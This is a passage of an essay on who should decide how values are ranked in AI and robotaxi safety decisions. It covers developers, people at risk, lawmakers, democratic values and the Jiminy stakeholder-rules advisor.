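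People can at least ask each other for such arguments. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) imagine a person who wants to ban abortion and tells a chatbot that the right to life takes precedence over a woman's right to choose. The chatbot asks "Why?", and the person's conclusion does not stand until they give a reason for that preference. If the person also supports the death penalty, the chatbot can point out the contradiction. The person might then limit the right to life to people who have not killed anyone.

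Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues acknowledge that people often cannot resolve a conflict between rights this way, and suggest looking at the consequences of each option instead. That may narrow the disagreement, but people can also disagree about how much each consequence matters.

A relativist holds that no ranking of values is better than any other. One can use value-based argumentation without accepting or rejecting this view, because the method only shows what follows from a ranking. People still have to argue about whether the ranking is a good one.

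### The developer

The developer knows the system best and may have to pay for any harm it causes. That knowledge is a good reason to listen to the developer about facts, such as how often a robotaxi stops unexpectedly. But it doesn't make an engineer any better than anyone else at judging whether a blind person's independence is worth delaying a fire engine.

Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harm, but only up to the amount it can lose. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage cannot pay for most of it. A company also profits if reviewers accept its safety case, so it has a reason to favour whichever ranking of values leads to approval.

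Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, argue that if any one party, whether manufacturer, government or user, defines moral behaviour for a machine, the rules will benefit that party and neglect everyone else's interests. They doubt that anyone would buy a device that reports every crime its owner commits, though a company could build one.

The developer's own ranking is usually enough to justify withholding a product, since other people rarely have a right to buy it. This does not mean the developer alone can decide to release a product, or to use it internally in a way that could endanger outsiders.

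### The people at risk

People who have not agreed to a risk seem to have a special claim to decide whether others may impose it on them. Britain's limits on nuclear risk partly reflect this idea, since they are stricter for a plant's neighbours than for its workers. Like those neighbours, San Francisco's pedestrians had not agreed to share the streets with Cruise's cars.

Letting these people decide is a problem because refusing a risk often leaves someone else in danger. Carla may be at risk if Hal takes her insulin, but Hal will die if he doesn't. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, a pedestrian who keeps the cars off the road exposes other pedestrians to worse drivers. Giving everyone at risk a veto could therefore rule out every option.

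People may also rank values differently depending on their role. Liao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would hit a wall and kill its only passenger to avoid killing several pedestrians. People would prefer such cars when they are walking, but would not want to buy one.

A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that people at risk can demand information, stricter limits and compensation even if they cannot forbid the risk. Similarly, Coleman holds that in the insulin case Hal may take the insulin but owes Carla a replacement.

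With a frontier AI model, almost everyone might have such a claim, including people in countries whose governments have no control over the developer, because a catastrophe would affect more than the developer's customers. Somebody then has to decide on behalf of the public as a whole.

### The lawmaker

Perelman thought that when the parties to a legal dispute appeal to different values, the judge should follow "the values which the legislative authority seeks to protect and advance". A regulator could do the same. Voters can remove legislators but not a nuclear inspector, so the inspector has good reason to use the legislature's ranking at work instead of their own.

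However, legislators rarely provide a complete ranking. British law still doesn't fix how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. In California, two agencies answerable to the same legislature judged Cruise by different standards of safety.

Society may also no longer hold the values that the legislature wrote into an old statute. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that a properly appointed court should reflect society's prevailing values. They quote Justice Marshall, who wrote in *Furman v Georgia* that respect for precedent "would bow to changing values".

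The gaps may mean that legislators should say more, but an official who has to decide this month cannot wait for a new law. Publishing the ranking behind the decision at least gives legislators something specific to overrule.

### An audience of all reasonable people

Perelman also had a more ambitious standard, the universal audience, which consists of all reasonable people. A speaker who wants to do more than win over a particular group should offer arguments that the universal audience would accept. Telling high earners that they deserve lower taxes may work at a party conference, but it would probably not convince the universal audience. A safety case that convinced only the developer's shareholders would also fail to meet this standard.

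Nobody can assemble the universal audience, so each speaker has to imagine its response. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca acknowledged that different people and cultures imagine it differently. George Christie, who disagreed with Coleman about the insulin, later wrote a book on the ideal audience in legal argument. He held that lawyers in different legal traditions have different audiences in mind. Sam Altman and Austin also have different audiences in mind. Altman thinks the "world" should accept some bad things, while Austin expects the public to refuse them.

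Imagining such an audience can still be useful. If a developer says that any reasonable person would accept a certain risk, people who do not accept it can ask why that is unreasonable.

Tompkins and Livingston could each have claimed that all reasonable people agreed with him. Objective acceptability is a more precise test, but no conclusion about who owned the fox passes it.

### Democratic values

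Philosophers of science have a similar debate about experts whose work involves value judgements, like the pathologists who had to classify doubtful slides. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* proposes that scientists who have to rely on values should use democratic ones instead of their own. The paper rejects two other ways of justifying public trust in such work, which are that scientists are open about the values they used, or that their values match those of the individual member of the public. Kristen Intemann and Greg Lusk have defended views related to Schroeder's.

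The robotaxi dispute illustrates the problems with the two alternatives to shared public values. Being open about values mainly helps readers who can redo the analysis, and few San Franciscans could have reclassified Cruise's collisions themselves. No single safety report could have matched the values of both the fire chief and the disability organisations. If everyone used the same public values, a company's analysts and a regulator's would at least settle doubtful cases the same way.

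But a majority's values may be unjust. The conference paper *science is no democracy* argues that democratic consensus is likely to ignore communities that society has historically marginalised. Its example is the National Bison Range on the Flathead Reservation in Montana. The federal government took the land from the reservation's tribes in 1908, and Congress returned it in 2020. If managers had followed the wider public's values during those years, they might have continued an old prejudice against the tribes. In San Francisco, a majority who can drive might likewise give too little weight to the independence of people who cannot.

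The same paper objects that the public often knows too little to make a sound value judgement, while the people who know enough are rarely neutral. The first half of this objection is weaker if members of the public can hear evidence before they answer, but the organisers still have to choose which experts present it.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?*, Schroeder argues in a later paper that scientists should sometimes object to the public's values or even veto them. Someone then has to decide which values to veto, which again raises the question of whose ranking should count. One solution is to fix some limits in advance, as constitutions do when they protect rights from majorities. A regulator whose founding law requires equal protection for all residents could refuse to give less weight to a minority's deaths, even if polls showed that most people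 favored doing so.

### The Jiminy advisor

Computer scientists face this problem when they build a machine that has to satisfy several groups at once. Liao and colleagues designed Jiminy, a program that advises a device such as a smart speaker on what it ought to do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the device may have to act too quickly to consult anyone, so each stakeholder supplies rules in advance. Jiminy turns the rules into arguments and looks for obligations that do not conflict.

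*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes an early version that relied on a ranking of values. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law's rules support calling the police, while the parents' and the manufacturer's rules oppose it. The ranking puts legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and health.

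Each side's arguments promote several values, so the home also needs a way to compare sets of values. Under one method, a set wins if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. The case for calling the police wins under this method because it includes legality. Another method compares only the lowest-ranked value in each set. Both sets include health, so the two sides tie. Even with an agreed ranking, whether the home calls the police depends on which method its designers choose.

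By 2023, Liao and colleagues no longer built in a single ranking of values, because people might never agree on one. The newer Jiminy ranks the stakeholders instead, but only as a last resort. The main example is a smart speaker that records its users and picks up evidence of a threat to many lives. Three stakeholders have supplied rules:

- **The law:** The speaker must comply with the law, and any company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
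- **The user:** The speaker should protect its users' privacy, and it should report grave dangers to society.
- **The manufacturer:** When there may be a grave danger, the speaker should collect data without asking permission. The manufacturer also states that being registered in Norway, as it is, counts as doing business there.

Jiminy works through four steps and can stop as soon as it finds no conflict.

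| Step | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. Consider each stakeholder separately | Comply with the law (law) *or* protect privacy (user) *or* collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| 2. Put all their arguments together | Collect data and report the threat *or* protect privacy |
| 3. Combine their rules into new arguments | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat *or* collect data and report the threat *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
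| 4. Rank the stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

The third step combines the manufacturer's statement about doing business in Norway with the law's rule about such companies, which produces a duty to comply with the GDPR. In the original example, this only adds another option. In a variant, the law permits companies in Norway not to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to follow the GDPR. The third step then settles the matter without ranking anyone, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

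In the original example, Jiminy needs the fourth step. Its priority rules put the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects data. They put the law above the user if there is a critical danger, and the user above the law otherwise.

The user's rules include both a duty to report the threat and a privacy rule that defeats that duty. Once the law defeats the privacy rule, no remaining rule blocks reporting the threat. Ranking one stakeholder first can therefore lead the speaker to follow another stakeholder's rule.

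### What justifies the order?

Liao and colleagues do not justify the order of priority. They say it depends on the field of use and assume that somebody has supplied it. They do include a safeguard to stop a stakeholder from using its own opinion of a situation to trigger a rule that gives that stakeholder priority.

The safeguard does not help if the stakeholders disagree about the threshold for a critical danger. The example treats the danger as a fact, though Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute it. Whoever sets the threshold decides when the law outranks the user. The Gemini safety case left a similar choice open by not defining "severe harm".

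The best reasons for putting the law first are that legislators answer to voters and that a threat to many lives affects people outside the household. These reasons are much weaker for a law against blasphemy, especially in a country without free elections. Liao and colleagues note that blasphemy and marijuana laws raise ethical concerns, but a rule that always puts the law first in an emergency would apply to good and bad laws alike.

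Jiminy's sequence of steps is easier to defend than its final ranking. It checks whether the arguments already settle the dispute, then whether the stakeholders' combined knowledge does, before it favours any stakeholder. A regulator could work the same way. In the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2, it would make sense for outsiders to test the monitoring before anyone argued over whether benefit should rank above protection.

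### Authority and correctness

A person can have the authority to decide without ranking values correctly. The CPUC had legal authority to issue Cruise's permit, but its three-to-one vote does not show that it gave the right weight to fire engines. Even if the fire chief's ranking was better, she had no power to refuse the permit. Justice Blackmun drew this distinction in his dissent on the death penalty.

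Many people who argue about a decision have no authority over it. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton point out that people who debate online whether colleges should ban fraternities cannot impose a ban. They can still be right, and they can try to persuade the people who have the power.

The authority to decide usually comes from a law, an election or the consent of the people affected, but a ranking of values is only as good as the reasons for it. The losing side can therefore obey a decision and keep arguing against it. Officials also owe the public an explanation of why they put one value above another, in addition to proof that they had the power to decide.

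People who cannot agree on the correct ranking can still judge each possible decision-maker by whether it profits from approval, whether it listens to those at risk, and whether voters can replace it or the officials who oversee it. By these tests, a regulator answerable to an elected legislature usually has a stronger claim to decide than the developer, even if the developer's ranking is wiser. The claim is weaker if the regulator depends on the developer for evidence, as the CPUC largely did, or if many of those at risk live abroad and cannot vote.

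Anthropic can set its own thresholds because it controls its models. But this control does not mean that the public has authorised Anthropic to accept risks on their behalf, or that Anthropic ranks benefit and protection correctly.
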